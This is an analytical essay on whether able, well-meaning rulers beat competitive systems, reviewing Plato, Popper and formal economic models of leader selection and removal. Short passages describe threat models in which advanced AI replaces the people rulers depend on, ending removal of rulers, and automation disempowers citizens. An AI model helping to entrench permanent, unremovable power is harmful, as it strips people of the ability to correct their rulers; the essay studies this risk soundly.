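# Can well-intentioned leaders outperform competitive systems? The evidence on how leaders are chosen, kept and removed

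## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Every state, firm and public body must decide who leads it and how, if at all, others can remove that person. Political thought offers two broad answers. One is to find an unusually able and well-intentioned ruler and leave that ruler free to act. The other is to doubt that such a ruler can be found reliably, and so let rivals displace whoever holds power through votes, markets, internal contests or conflict. Any arrangement that lets rivals do this is a competitive system. The debate began in ancient Greece and continues today over strong presidents, the economic record of Singapore and China, and how much control the founders of AI companies should have.

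### Plato's philosopher-kings

Plato gave the classic case for finding the right ruler in *The Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. His main speaker, Socrates, claims that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers. By a philosopher Plato meant someone who loves truth, cares little for money or bodily pleasure, and knows what justice is.

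The argument rests on a comparison with a ship. The captain is tall and strong but a little deaf, short-sighted and not much of a navigator. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how. They praise anyone who helps them seize the helm as a real pilot, and they dismiss the man who studies the seasons, stars and winds as a useless stargazer. The quarrel rewards only skill at winning the helm, which is different from skill at steering.

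Plato thought courting public approval did further damage. He compared the teachers of ambitious men to the keeper of a huge animal, who learns which sounds soothe or anger it and then calls whatever pleases it good. He thought gifted young men fared worst, because friends who foresee their power flatter them early. His remedy therefore concerns rulers' motives as well as their knowledge. In the *Republic*, included in *The Complete Plato*, Socrates holds that the best-governed state is the one whose rulers are most reluctant to govern.

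The case for placing few constraints on such a ruler is that he can act quickly. In the fourth book of Plato's *Laws* (trans. R. G. Bury, 1926), a speaker argues that a monarch can quickly change a whole state's habits by first behaving as he wants others to behave. Modern writers make the same case about economic policy. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) collects several examples, including the economist Gary Becker's claim that visionary leaders achieve more in autocracies because they need not heed legislatures, courts or the press. Becker's example was Deng Xiaoping, who opened Chinese farming to private incentives in the late 1970s, after which farm output rose sharply. The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave a reason why voters might block such leaders. A government that invests more must leave less for people to consume now, and people who feel the loss may vote against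 it.

Becker acknowledged that misguided strong leaders do major damage, and that democracies have fewer great successes but also fewer long disasters. The case for giving leaders a free hand therefore depends on getting the right person.

### Popper's reply

The philosopher Karl Popper doubted that anyone could count on having good rulers. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that Plato was wrong to start by asking who should rule. Everyone agrees that the best should rule, but this doesn't help, since even Plato's followers admit that rulers often fall short. Popper asked instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought the most important thing about a government was whether its people could remove it without bloodshed. He called governments that pass this test democracies and the rest tyrannies, but said he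 did not care about the labels.

Popper doubted the search for the best ruler because people in authority tend to choose those who obey them and respond to their influence. They screen out doubters, although Popper thought independence of mind was the core of intellectual excellence. He saw this pattern in armies and political parties, where the leader's faithful assistant seldom makes a capable successor. A wise king might name the next king himself, but then one accident could undo the state, and planning against such accidents means designing an institution.

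Popper held that a bad policy which citizens can work peacefully to change is preferable to submission to a tyrant, however wise. He did not claim that democratic policies are right, or even better than a benevolent tyrant's, so a successful autocrat does not refute him, though the success may show what people give up by following his preference. To refute the argument, a Platonist would need evidence that people can recognise good rulers in advance and that those rulers stay good.

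In *On the Theory of Democracy*, published in the magazine *Der Spiegel* in 1987, Popper added that a government voters can throw out has a strong reason to keep people content with it. Plato would have replied that keeping people content is what an animal-keeper does. Whether the fear of dismissal makes leaders serve the public or merely please it depends on how well the public can judge results, which is a question for evidence.

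The right to vote also does not guarantee that a bad government will be removed. Popper complained that under proportional representation a party can lose its majority and still govern with a small partner's help. Where the opposition is weak, voters may keep a bad government because nothing else looks better. In *Democracy Without Democrats*, the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf (2004) asked what becomes of Popper's test if voters remove the leaders who believe in democracy. Popper had conceded in 1945 that no foolproof protection against tyranny exists.

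Plato grew more doubtful about unchecked rulers as he aged. In the ninth book of the *Laws*, he wrote that even a man who fully understood the public interest would drift towards his own once he controlled the state and answered to nobody. He allowed an exception for a person with a divine gift for ruling, but found almost no such people and settled for the rule of law as second best. He also warned that where men fight for office, the winners often monopolise power and shut out the losers and their descendants, which ends the competition.

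### What counts as a good intention

Almost every ruler claims to serve the general good, and a selfish one may actually serve it for years. The economist Mancur Olson, whose argument Easterly summarises, argued that a dictator who expects to stay in power for a long time gains from future growth and so has a reason to promote it, much as a bandit who settles in a valley does better by letting the farmers prosper. It is therefore hard to judge a ruler's motives from good results alone.

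A well-intentioned leader is one who puts the institution's output ahead of their own hold on power when the two conflict. Such a leader promotes a brilliant deputy who might replace them, or publishes bad figures before a vote. This definition doesn't include competence, so a well-intentioned leader can still be wrong about what the institution needs.

The older, looser phrase "benevolent autocrat" usually means a ruler without effective checks who is supposed to use power for the general good. The economists Jacqueline Coolidge and Susan Rose-Ackerman gave it a narrower sense, quoted in Rizio and Skali's *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (2020), in which the benevolent autocrat "wants to maximize economic output by allowing the market to work" and intervenes only to correct market failures. This definition builds one economic doctrine into the idea of benevolence,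 but it gives researchers something to measure, namely growth. Rizio and Skali found journalists and commentators applying the label less carefully, to Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines, Sultan Qaboos of Oman and even Francisco Franco.

Autocrats also differ in how freely they can act. In a personalist regime, power rests with one person or a small circle. In an institutionalized autocracy, a party, an army or a legislature constrains the ruler to some degree.

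### Four questions inside the one

People who ask whether good leaders outperform competition are usually asking several questions at once: how good are the people who gain power, how much can a leader change, how fast do bad leaders leave, and how does power affect those who hold it?

Leader selection is the process that decides who gains power, and so which abilities and motives leaders tend to have. Plato's analogy of the ship and Popper's argument about obedient deputies are both about selection. If the process rewards hunger for power, few well-intentioned people will become leaders, however well they might have governed.

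How much a leader can change depends on discretion, also called slack, which is the room to choose policies without losing office over them. Discretion magnifies the effects of both good and bad leadership. Deng used it to give Chinese farmers more freedom. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997, used it to amass about $5 billion while average income there halved, according to Rizio and Skali.

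The removal rate is the chance per year that a leader of a given quality loses the position. At a constant 25 percent a year, a bad leader lasts four years on average; at 5 percent, twenty years. The difference between the rates for bad and good leaders matters as much as the speed of removal, because a system that removes everyone quickly does not favor good leaders. Incumbency advantage and entrenchment both slow removal. Incumbency advantage is the edge a sitting leader often has over an equally good challenger, such as a familiar name or control of the agenda. Entrenchment is the ability to stay on despite poor performance, through rules, loyal appointees, share votes or force.

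The threat of removal can also change how leaders behave in office. Suppose a town can vote out its mayor. If voters learn that she is incompetent and replace her, the election has improved the selection of mayors. If she repairs the water mains because she fears losing, the election has controlled the mayor already in office, which is called sanctioning. A selfish mayor needs that threat, but a well-intentioned one would have repaired the mains anyway, and the threat may push her to put off a repair that is necessary but unpopular. Economists have built formal models of when voters should accept that risk to control selfish leaders.

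The last question is how leaders change, a question Plato raised against his own view in the *Laws*. Leaders may become corrupt, lose touch as critics around them fall silent, or keep using a method that has stopped working.

A founder-run company shows how the answers can differ. If a founder owns 15 percent of the shares, and each of hers carries ten votes while everyone else's carry one, she controls about 64 percent of the votes. Selection looks good, since she built the product that made the firm successful. She also has wide discretion, and can spend three years' profits on an idea that the board would never approve from a hired manager. But nobody can remove her, and after fifteen years the colleagues who used to argue with her may have left. An investor could reasonably want her in charge in year three and regret it in year fifteen, so it can be true of the same firm that founders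 do better and that founder control is dangerous.

### When nobody can correct the choice

No autocrat has ruled forever so far, and rulers need other people to stay in power. Popper stressed that even the most powerful tyrant depends on his secret police, henchmen and hangmen, and must make concessions to keep them. He added that this holds only as long as one man cannot gather enough physical power to dominate everyone else.

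People who study the long-term future, meaning humanity's prospects over centuries and beyond, worry about a technology that would end people's ability to remove their rulers. Some forecasters think advanced AI could do this by replacing the police and soldiers on whom rulers now depend. The removal rate would then fall towards zero, and a society would in effect choose its ruler once. If the choosers were right nine times in ten, there would still be a one-in-ten chance of a bad ruler, who would ruin the society's whole future instead of some years of it.

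A Platonist can answer that permanence is an advantage if the ruler is good, since competition might bring in someone worse. This is a reasonable argument, but it requires confidence both in the original choice and in the ruler's character after decades of unchecked power.

### What the evidence can settle

No single method can answer all four questions. In a natural experiment, one of the methods below, chance rather than the researcher assigns the condition being studied.

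| Kind of evidence | What researchers can learn from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Which assumptions lead to which conclusions | Whether real leaders and voters fit the assumptions |
| Natural experiments, such as a ruler's sudden death | Whether it matters who rules | Whether the findings carry over to firms or to new technologies |
| Growth records | How often booms and slumps occur under each kind of regime | How much of either the ruler caused |
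| Removal rates in politics and business | Whether poor performers leave sooner than good ones | Whether their successors are better |
| Laboratory and field experiments | How a selection method or a grant of power changes behaviour | Whether small stakes and short terms resemble high office |
| The record of AI companies | How founders and boards act under pressure in the industry at issue | Whether a handful of recent cases is typical |
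| Forecasts about advanced AI | Which routes to permanent rule look plausible | How likely they are, since no past case exists to check against |

A leader's sudden death offers the cleanest test of whether leaders matter, because its timing is unrelated to the state of the economy. But growth can rise or fall after such a death. Rizio and Skali point out that the best-known study of this kind, by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, could show that leaders had an effect but not whether it was good or bad.

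Studying only economic booms can also make autocracy look better than it is. Easterly summarised the research up to 2011 as finding no robust difference in average growth between autocracies and democracies, but a wider spread among autocracies. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 100 autocracies boom and ten collapse, while two of 100 democracies boom and two collapse. Autocracies then account for ten of the twelve booms, so an observer who studies only booms will conclude that autocracy works. But a country that chose autocracy would be as likely to collapse as to boom, with a one-in-ten chance of each.

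A leader's reputation is even weaker evidence. Rizio and Skali cite experiments by Roberto Weber and colleagues in which people credited leaders with group results that the leaders could not control.

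## Formal models of how leaders are selected and kept

A leader's results and reputation reveal little about motives, so economists who build formal models start by assuming what leaders want. They also specify what voters can see and who can remove whom, then work out how each person would act. The conclusions are only as good as the assumptions, but readers can see which assumption each conclusion depends on. In models of leadership, the conclusions depend heavily on whether leaders differ from one another and whether those already in office can block their own removal.

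### Controlling leaders who are all alike

The first models include no well-intentioned leaders. In *The Control of Politicians* (1973), the economist Barro assumed that all candidates are identical and self-interested. An officeholder in his model earns a salary and what Barro called political income, which comes from overpaying government contractors. The contractors return part of the money as campaign contributions, lecture fees or business for the politician's law firm. Political income rises with public spending, so an officeholder whom nobody can remove spends more than the public wants.

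Elections let voters set a ceiling. They re-elect an incumbent who keeps spending below it and dismiss one who doesn't. But the ceiling cannot be too strict, because the incumbent always has the option of taking the maximum now and losing office. To make another term worth having, voters must let him take at least

L = M(1 − d) + (w − s)d

a year, where M is the most he could take, s is his salary, w is what he could earn outside politics, and d is the present value of a dollar that arrives one term later. Suppose the salary equals the outside wage and the politician discounts future income at 5 percent a year. With four-year terms, voters have to let him take about 18 percent of the maximum. With two-year terms the figure is about 10 percent, and with six-year terms 26 percent. A higher salary allows voters to be stricter, since the politician has more to lose. Barro concluded that elections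 control officeholders only in part.

Elections don't control politicians at all in their last term. A politician who plans to retire has no reason to fear defeat and takes as much as possible. Barro thought political parties might help by making a pension or a later appointment depend on good conduct.

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, pointed out that an incumbent's lack of reason to behave well in a last term also affects earlier terms. Voters who know that an incumbent is seeking a last term will refuse it. The term before then becomes the last, so the incumbent has no reason to behave well in that one either, and so on back to the first. Ferejohn avoided this problem by assuming that the competitors last forever, as parties roughly do.

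Ferejohn also assumed that voters cannot see what the officeholder does, only the result, which is his effort multiplied by circumstances such as the state of the world economy. Voters set a standard and re-elect anyone who meets it. The officeholder learns the circumstances before choosing his effort. If they are good, he can meet the standard with moderate effort. If they are bad, meeting it would take more effort than the office is worth to him, so he does nothing and accepts defeat. Voters therefore need a standard high enough to require effort but not so high that he gives up too often. In the simplest case, circumstances are equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from zero to one, and the officeholder tries to meet the standard only when they are above one half, so in half of all terms he makes no effort and is voted out.

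Voters have less control in a two-party system than in one with many parties, because a defeated party will probably return when the other does badly, and so loses less by defeat. Voters who disagree with each other may have no control at all. Suppose each voter judges the incumbent by what he or she personally receives. The incumbent needs only a bare majority, so he favors the voters who demand least. Those left out lower their demands to get in, others undercut them, and this continues until the incumbent gives nothing to anyone. Ferejohn proposed that voters judge incumbents by overall performance instead, though he admitted they would disagree about how to measure it.

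In both models the replacement is identical to the person who left, so an election can discipline leaders through the threat of removal but can't replace them with better ones. This fits Popper's advice to plan for bad rulers, but neither model allows for a well-intentioned one. In a footnote, Barro suggested using his model to ask whether a person who refused all political income would find it worthwhile to enter politics.

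### Telling good leaders from bad

If leaders differ, voters can also use elections to choose better ones. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, the political scientist Fearon (1999) distinguished selecting good types from sanctioning poor performance, and argued that the first interferes with the second. Suppose a mayor's town does badly through no fault of her own. Under Ferejohn's rule, voters must dismiss her or their threat isn't credible. But if they think she is even slightly better than her challenger, they will keep her, because dismissing her would leave them worse off. Since she can foresee this, a rule of punishing bad results is credible only if voters see no difference between the candidates.

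The economist Besley's *Principled agents?* (2006) studied leaders who differ in their motives, and found that selection and sanctioning can then work together. *Paying Politicians*, his lecture on politicians' salaries, sets out a version of the argument. A politician can serve two terms and makes one decision in each. The right decision depends on a fact that only the politician knows, such as whether a bridge really needs replacing. Voters learn only whether they ended up better off. A good politician ("congruent" in Besley's terms) always decides as voters would want. A bad one ("dissonant") can collect a private benefit by deciding the other way. Both value holding office.

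The reasoning starts from the end. In the second term a bad politician faces no further election, so he always takes the private benefit. In the first term he weighs the benefit on offer now against the value of coming back, and he behaves well if

r ≤ β(μ + E)

Here r is the private benefit available now, E is the value of a term in office, μ is the private benefit he expects to take in the second term, and β is his discount factor. If E is 100, μ is 50 and β is 0.9, a second term is worth 135 to him today. He will therefore turn down a bribe of 80 in his first term but accept one of 150, even though he will then lose re-election. If he expects to take more in a second term, he will refuse larger bribes in his first.

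Voters cannot tell a good politician from a bad one who is behaving, so they re-elect both. If half of new politicians are good and 40 percent of the bad ones behave, then 70 of every 100 serve the voters well in their first term, but only 50 of those 70 are good. The other 20 return for a second term and do as they please. With half of new politicians good and β at 0.9, Besley's formulas give these results:

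| Bad politicians who behave in their first term | First terms that serve voters | Share of returning politicians who are good | Voters' welfare, relative to a world of good politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 66% |
| 20% | 60% | 83% | 68% |
| 40% | 70% | 71% | 71% |

Better discipline makes selection worse, because good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good character. In this model voters still benefit overall, because they gain more from discipline than they lose from worse selection. But if more than about 41 percent of bad politicians behaved in their first term, voters would do better to replace everybody after one term, since a newcomer who fears dismissal would serve them better than a returning politician who doesn't. Good behaviour would then no longer earn re-election, so bad politicians would have no reason to behave.

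A good record that a leader built while others could dismiss him is weak evidence of how he would act if he were given a permanent position and could not be removed.

Besley also asked who would want the job. Bad politicians expect private benefits on top of the salary, so they will give up better-paid work for office. Suppose half of the population is good, a good person will leave a job that pays up to 100, and a bad person will leave one that pays up to 150. If both groups have the same range of outside earnings, only 40 percent of the people willing to serve are good. Higher salaries raise that share, unless good people feel so strong a duty that they would serve for little pay. Higher pay then mainly attracts bad people.

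Elections can also make good politicians behave badly. Besley describes a variant in which bad politicians favour one decision and voters see the results only after the next election. A good politician may then choose the opposite, even though this is against the voters' interests, to show that he isn't bad. The temptation grows with the value of the office. A leader who is well-intentioned in the strict sense would resist it, and might lose the election as a result.

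Besley's model has a two-term limit, so it doesn't show what happens over a long series of elections. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) drops the limit. In each period, voters look at the incumbent's record and either keep him or replace him with a new politician drawn from the pool. Good politicians always make an effort, while opportunists want office and dislike effort.

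The outcome depends on how easily voters can discipline the opportunists. Discipline is weak when politicians find effort burdensome or are impatient, or when results are a poor guide to effort. Kartik and colleagues proved that when discipline is weak, voters always end up with a good politician and keep him for ever. If good politicians are scarce, a newcomer will almost certainly shirk, so voters are slow to dismiss anyone. But voters eventually identify an opportunist from his poor results, and every good politician has some chance of building a reputation strong enough to survive bad luck.

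Where discipline is strong, the outcome depends largely on what people expect of each other. In one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from alone), even opportunists work hard in every period. In others, voters sometimes dismiss an incumbent with a good record because they expect him to slack off, and opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. Kartik and colleagues take this as a warning to campaigns to shake up entrenched bureaucracies, since officials who expect to lose their jobs whatever they do have no reason to work.

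The long-run result under weak discipline looks much like Plato's ideal of a good ruler who governs indefinitely, except that voters could still remove him. Reaching that result may take a great many leaders. It also requires that good leaders never turn bad, which Plato himself came to doubt, and that bad ones leave when voted out.

### When sitting members can block change

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2009), in *Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments*, studied what happens when incumbents have a say in their own replacement. They assumed that everyone knows exactly how competent everyone else is. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, they said they made this assumption because difficulty in spotting talent may explain why incompetent people are appointed, but not why they stay once everyone has seen their work.

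In their model, a government of fixed size k runs a society of n people. Its competence is the sum of its members' competence, and everyone benefits from it, for instance through better public services. Members also get a personal reward from office, large enough that anyone would rather sit in a bad government than live under a good one. Changing the government requires the support of a majority of the population and the consent of at least *l* sitting members. If *l* is zero, incumbents have no special power, which the three economists call perfect democracy. They treat a higher *l* as less democratic. People are patient, so they care about where a change will eventually lead as well as its immediate effects.

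Their small example has six people, governments of three, and one sitting member whose consent is necessary. The people are numbered from 1, the most competent, to 6, the least, and here have illustrative competence scores of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The best government is persons 1, 2 and 3, with a total score of 15, and the worst is persons 4, 5 and 6, with a total of 6. Suppose the worst government is in office.

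Person 4 might consider bringing in person 1 to replace person 6. The new government of 1, 4 and 5 would score 11, and person 4 would keep his seat. But person 1 would then be a sitting member, and his consent alone would be enough for the next change. He would agree to a government of 1, 2 and 3, because he would stay in office and the government would be better. Persons 2, 3 and 6 would also vote for it, making four votes out of six. Person 4 would have a better government for a short time and then lose his seat permanently.

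The same thing would happen with any other mixed government, because it would include at least one of the top three people, who would consent to the move to 1, 2 and 3. With only six people, every alternative to the worst government includes someone from the top three. Persons 4, 5 and 6 can see that any change would end with all of them out of office, so none of them consents, and the worst government lasts for ever. Person 1 could promise to protect person 4, but once he was in office nothing would force him to keep the promise.

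Giving incumbents more power can lead to a better government. If two sitting members must consent to a change, person 1 cannot remove persons 4 and 5 without help from one of them. Neither will help him remove the other, because the one who helped would be removed next. Persons 4 and 5 can therefore safely let person 1 in, and the worst government is replaced by one that scores 11. If all three members must consent, the worst government stays, because any change would remove at least one of them.

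| Sitting members who must consent | What replaces the government of 4, 5 and 6 | Resulting score | Government after person 4 overtakes person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 and 3 | 15 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| 1 | Nothing | 6 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| 2 | 1, 4 and 5 | 11 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| 3 | Nothing | 6 | 4, 5 and 6 |

Acemoglu and colleagues proved more general versions of these results. In their model, perfect democracy always produces the most competent government. Giving incumbents any power over their replacement, even a requirement that one current member consent, allows at least one worse government to last forever, and sometimes that is the worst one possible. Systems between perfect democracy and full dictatorship can't be ranked by the quality of their governments, so a more democratic system can have a worse government. They think this fits the studies that found no clear link between democracy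 and economic performance, and they offer it as a reason why the regimes of the time in Iran, Russia, Venezuela and Zimbabwe resisted bringing in competent technocrats.

The last column of the table shows what happens when conditions change. Governments need different skills at different times, and Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of Winston Churchill, whose skills suited war better than peace. Suppose person 4 becomes more competent than person 3, so that the best government is now 1, 2 and 4. If only one member must consent, person 4 will now agree to the change, because he has a safe seat in the government that follows. If all three must consent, persons 5 and 6 still block it. In this model, democracy's reliable advantage is that it adapts. When such shocks happen occasionally, but not too often, a more democratic system is more likely to have the best government in the long run.

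Security in office can help dictatorships adapt as well. A secure king can appoint able ministers without fearing that they will push him out, whereas any member of a military junta might be removed next. Acemoglu and colleagues found that a royal dictatorship may therefore do better than a junta when conditions change. They add that choosing leaders by lot, as the ancient Greeks sometimes did, might break up bad governments that would otherwise last.

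These results depend heavily on the assumption that everyone wants office more than good government. Suppose person 6 is well-intentioned enough to give up his seat for a better government. If only one member must consent, his consent is enough, and persons 1, 2 and 3 take over. If all three must consent, persons 4 and 5 would have to be well-intentioned too. So the more members have to agree to a change, the more well-intentioned people a bad government must contain before anyone can replace it. Other economists and political scientists put less weight on vetoes. Selectorate theory, for example, traces bad policy to the small number of supporters some rulers need to please.

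### What removal rates imply

All of these models have implications for how fast good and bad leaders leave. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers, shows why this matters. Let p be the share of new leaders who are bad, b the removal rate of bad leaders and g that of good ones. A bad leader then stays 1/b years on average and a good one 1/g years. Out of 100 new leaders, the bad ones serve 100p/b years in total and the good ones 100(1 − p)/g. The share of time under bad leaders is therefore

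S = (p/b) / (p/b + (1 − p)/g)

Suppose half of new leaders are bad and good leaders lose office at a rate of 5 percent a year. If bad leaders lose it at 10 percent a year, society spends a third of its time under them. If they entrench themselves and lose office at only 2 percent a year, the share rises to 71 percent, even though new leaders are no worse than before.

The same formula is easier to read as odds:

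S / (1 − S) = p / (1 − p) × g / b

The odds of being under a bad leader equal the odds of picking one, multiplied by the removal rate for good leaders and divided by the removal rate for bad ones. Removing both kinds twice as fast therefore leaves the share of years under bad leaders unchanged.

The models above differ mainly in what they imply about this ratio. When incumbents hold a veto and the worst government is in place, b is zero and all years are bad. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, under weak discipline, every bad leader eventually leaves and some good leader stays for ever, so the share of bad years falls towards zero. Besley's model is harder to express as this ratio, because a bad politician who behaves well to win re-election stays longer but also does less harm in his first term. Researchers have measured removal rates for both politicians and chief executives, so b and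 g can be estimated.

A society could instead choose one permanent ruler, who has a probability P of being bad. If a year under a good leader is worth G and a year under a bad one is worth B, the permanent ruler is worth G − P(G − B) a year on average. The competitive system is worth G − S(G − B), where S is the share of years spent under bad leaders. The permanent ruler does better on average only if P is smaller than S.

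In the first example above, a permanent ruler would outperform the competitive system only if the chance of picking a bad one were below one in three. In the second, where bad leaders entrench themselves, a permanent ruler would do better even if that chance were one in two.

If a society would choose its permanent ruler the same way it chooses its other leaders, then P equals p, and the permanent ruler does better only if good leaders lose office faster than bad ones. Even a competitive system that is slow to remove bad leaders does better than a permanent ruler if it removes good ones a little more slowly. Someone who prefers a permanent ruler must therefore argue either that competition removes the wrong people or that a one-time choice would be much more careful. If bad leaders leave office twice as fast as good ones, the one-time choice must more than halve the odds of picking a bad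 leader. For example, if the usual method picks a bad leader one time in ten, the one-time choice must do so less than one time in nineteen.

S is a long-run average, which a competitive system takes time to reach. The first leader is bad with probability p, and in the first example about half of the gap between p and S closes in nine years, so the competitive system looks a little worse over short periods.

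A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes a good ruler stays good. If a good permanent ruler has a 1 percent chance each year of turning bad and staying that way, the chance that the ruler is still good after 70 years is just under half, and over centuries it falls towards zero. Leaders in a competitive system may also turn bad, but they then leave at the faster rate b.

The calculation also assumes that permanent and removable rulers do equal amounts of good and harm, although a ruler whom nobody can remove has more discretion. Suppose a good ruler is worth 1 a year if removable and 1.2 if permanent, because nobody obstructs a permanent ruler's useful reforms, while a bad ruler of either kind is worth nothing. In the first example, the highest chance of a bad permanent ruler that a society could accept then rises from 33 to 44 percent. But if a bad permanent ruler does harm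 and is worth −1 a year, that limit falls to 24 percent.

Finally, two systems with the same average can carry very different risks. If P and S are both one third, people in the competitive system will have both good and bad years, while people who choose a permanent ruler depend entirely on that one choice. A society that dislikes risk would want P to be well below one third before it gave up the power to remove its rulers.

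## What limits a well-intentioned leader: outside competition and rivals within

Competitors outside an institution and rivals within it can limit how much good a well-intentioned leader does. A chief executive who refuses to cut safety testing may lose customers to a firm that cuts it. A president who closes a corrupt ministry may lose the support of generals who profited from it and can switch to a rival. Either kind of pressure can cost a well-intentioned leader the job, or push them into acting much as a selfish leader would.

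### Losing to less scrupulous rivals

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument that competition defeats good intentions to AI. It begins with why economies and governments serve people at all. People vote, choose what to buy, and supply the labour, taxes and soldiers that firms and states need, so even an autocrat cannot neglect them completely. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI systems did most of the work, other governments could end up in the same position.

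A leader who saw this coming might refuse to go along, for example by keeping people in charge of a company's investments and suppliers. But if AI systems made those decisions faster and better, a rival that relied on them would undercut the company and attract its investors. A government with human soldiers and officials could fall behind one that had automated their work. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that leaders who hold out will eventually be replaced by those who don't. They doubt that governments would protect the holdouts, because firms can spend some of their profits from automation on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

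Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback loops in this account push in the same direction. People who lose work or influence can organise, and the fear of losing it may be enough to make them do so, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. He thinks serious social conflict over AI is likely, possibly before the most advanced systems exist. A leader who resists might therefore have the support of a large movement. Jedlička's historical examples show that people have often shaped how societies use a technology, but not that those who resist usually win.

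Whether resistance can work depends on why the careful leader is losing. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two reasons. Sometimes all the competitors would rather slow down, like two countries in an arms race that would both prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. They all want an agreement, though it may be hard to enforce.

The harder case is a competitor whose values are themselves an advantage. A good competitor can usually copy whatever a bad one does to win and then use the winnings differently, but not if winning requires something it won't do, such as lying, exploiting people or acting without taking time to think. Carlsmith's extreme example is a civilisation of "locusts" that want only to grow and consume. They would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, and nobody could negotiate with them to stop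 the waste because they don't mind it.

A well-intentioned leader has a milder handicap of this kind. A rival who hides bad figures and holds back able deputies gains an advantage and has no reason to give it up. Only rules that bind both leader and rival, such as independent audits, can remove it. Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to the whole world and found the result frightening, because restraining ruthless competitors everywhere would take a great deal of central control. That control might be oppressive or stop people from learning and experimenting. He still thought the best futures would require a good deal of such control.

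Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the rise of farming to show how competition can lead almost everyone to live in a way that few would have chosen. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming.

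Assadi names three conditions that could prevent a future of this kind. A world government could ban profitable or militarily useful practices that nobody wants. Strong coordination could do the same without a central authority. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, for example, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and rotating through them. They enforced these rules themselves. Finally, defence might become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life partly because farming peoples could not reach them by sea.

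If competition always prevails when all three conditions are missing, then

P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who put these at 70, 60 and 50 percent would have to accept at least a 21 percent chance that competition decides the future. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular numbers. The point is that a person can dismiss the danger only by being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

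Each of these three ways of limiting competition would also protect bad leaders. A world government would have no foreign rivals to expose its failures. Firms that can agree to test their products properly can also agree to raise prices. A border that no army can cross, like the one that protected the Andamanese, would also protect a tyrant.

### How much room competition leaves

Leaders today do make inefficient choices and survive. Assadi mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably reduced their growth. Leaders have this freedom because most societies now live far above subsistence and can tolerate some waste, and because technology changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate inefficient practices before conditions change. If growth and invention slow down, leaders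 may lose some of this freedom.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits. It has to do better than its actual competitors, who may be quite bad. So the head of a firm that is well ahead can spend money on things that earn no profit.

Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the players are level again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm or dynasty that has lasted a century may simply have been lucky.

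Milton Friedman claimed that a business that doesn't act as if it were maximising its returns will lose resources and can survive only on money from outside. Blume and Easley (2002) quote this claim in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* and test it with models. When firms could grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, those that maximised profits drove out the others under reasonable conditions. This didn't always happen when firms could also raise money from investors who disagreed about their prospects. Investors with mistaken expectations sometimes kept unprofitable policies going indefinitely, and their wealth could even grow. A leader who puts something else ahead of profit, or who is incompetent, can therefore last if the backers are loyal or mistaken enough.

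How long a leader can hold out also depends on how much the good policy slows growth. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one grows 10 percent a year by cutting corners while the careful one grows 8 percent. The careful firm takes 38 years to fall to half its rival's size, which is longer than most careers. If the rival grows 30 percent a year and the careful firm 10 percent, it takes about four years. A chief executive can therefore keep to a careful policy much longer in a slow industry than in a boom.

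Scott Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (2020) makes a case for shielding leaders from some competition. Alexander imagines animals that need three separate mutations to grow an eye, each of which is a disadvantage until the animal has all three. Eyes evolve only under moderate competition. If competition is intense, animals with just the first mutation always die out, and without any competition, animals with eyes have no advantage and don't spread.

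Alexander's business examples follow the same pattern. Japan put high tariffs on foreign cars after the Second World War, which gave Toyota time to develop a better way of making cars. Toyota then had to sell in the American market, where buyers could compare its cars with others. Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone monopoly, invented the transistor and the laser. Xerox had a near-monopoly on photocopiers, and its researchers developed much of the modern personal computer, but other companies brought it to market first. Alexander admits that monopolies can also stagnate, and he describes his historical examples as amateur speculation.

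A strong objection, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that most new ideas are bad, so a government that simply shelters companies will mostly shelter bad ones. According to the comment, Bell Labs did well because it researched things its parent company could use. On this view, the hard part is choosing whom to protect, which is again a problem of leader selection. A ten-year funding guarantee that helps a gifted laboratory director finish something difficult would also keep a poor one in place for ten years. Discretion is useful only if the people who grant it can tell good directors from poor ones or can take it back.

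### What a secure ruler gains from restraint

Mancur Olson's 1993 article *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* suggests that even a selfish ruler may use a secure position well. It compares roving bandits with a stationary bandit, who resembles such a ruler. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves, and people who expect this produce very little. A stationary bandit keeps the others out and takes a regular share. Olson thought autocratic government could begin this way.

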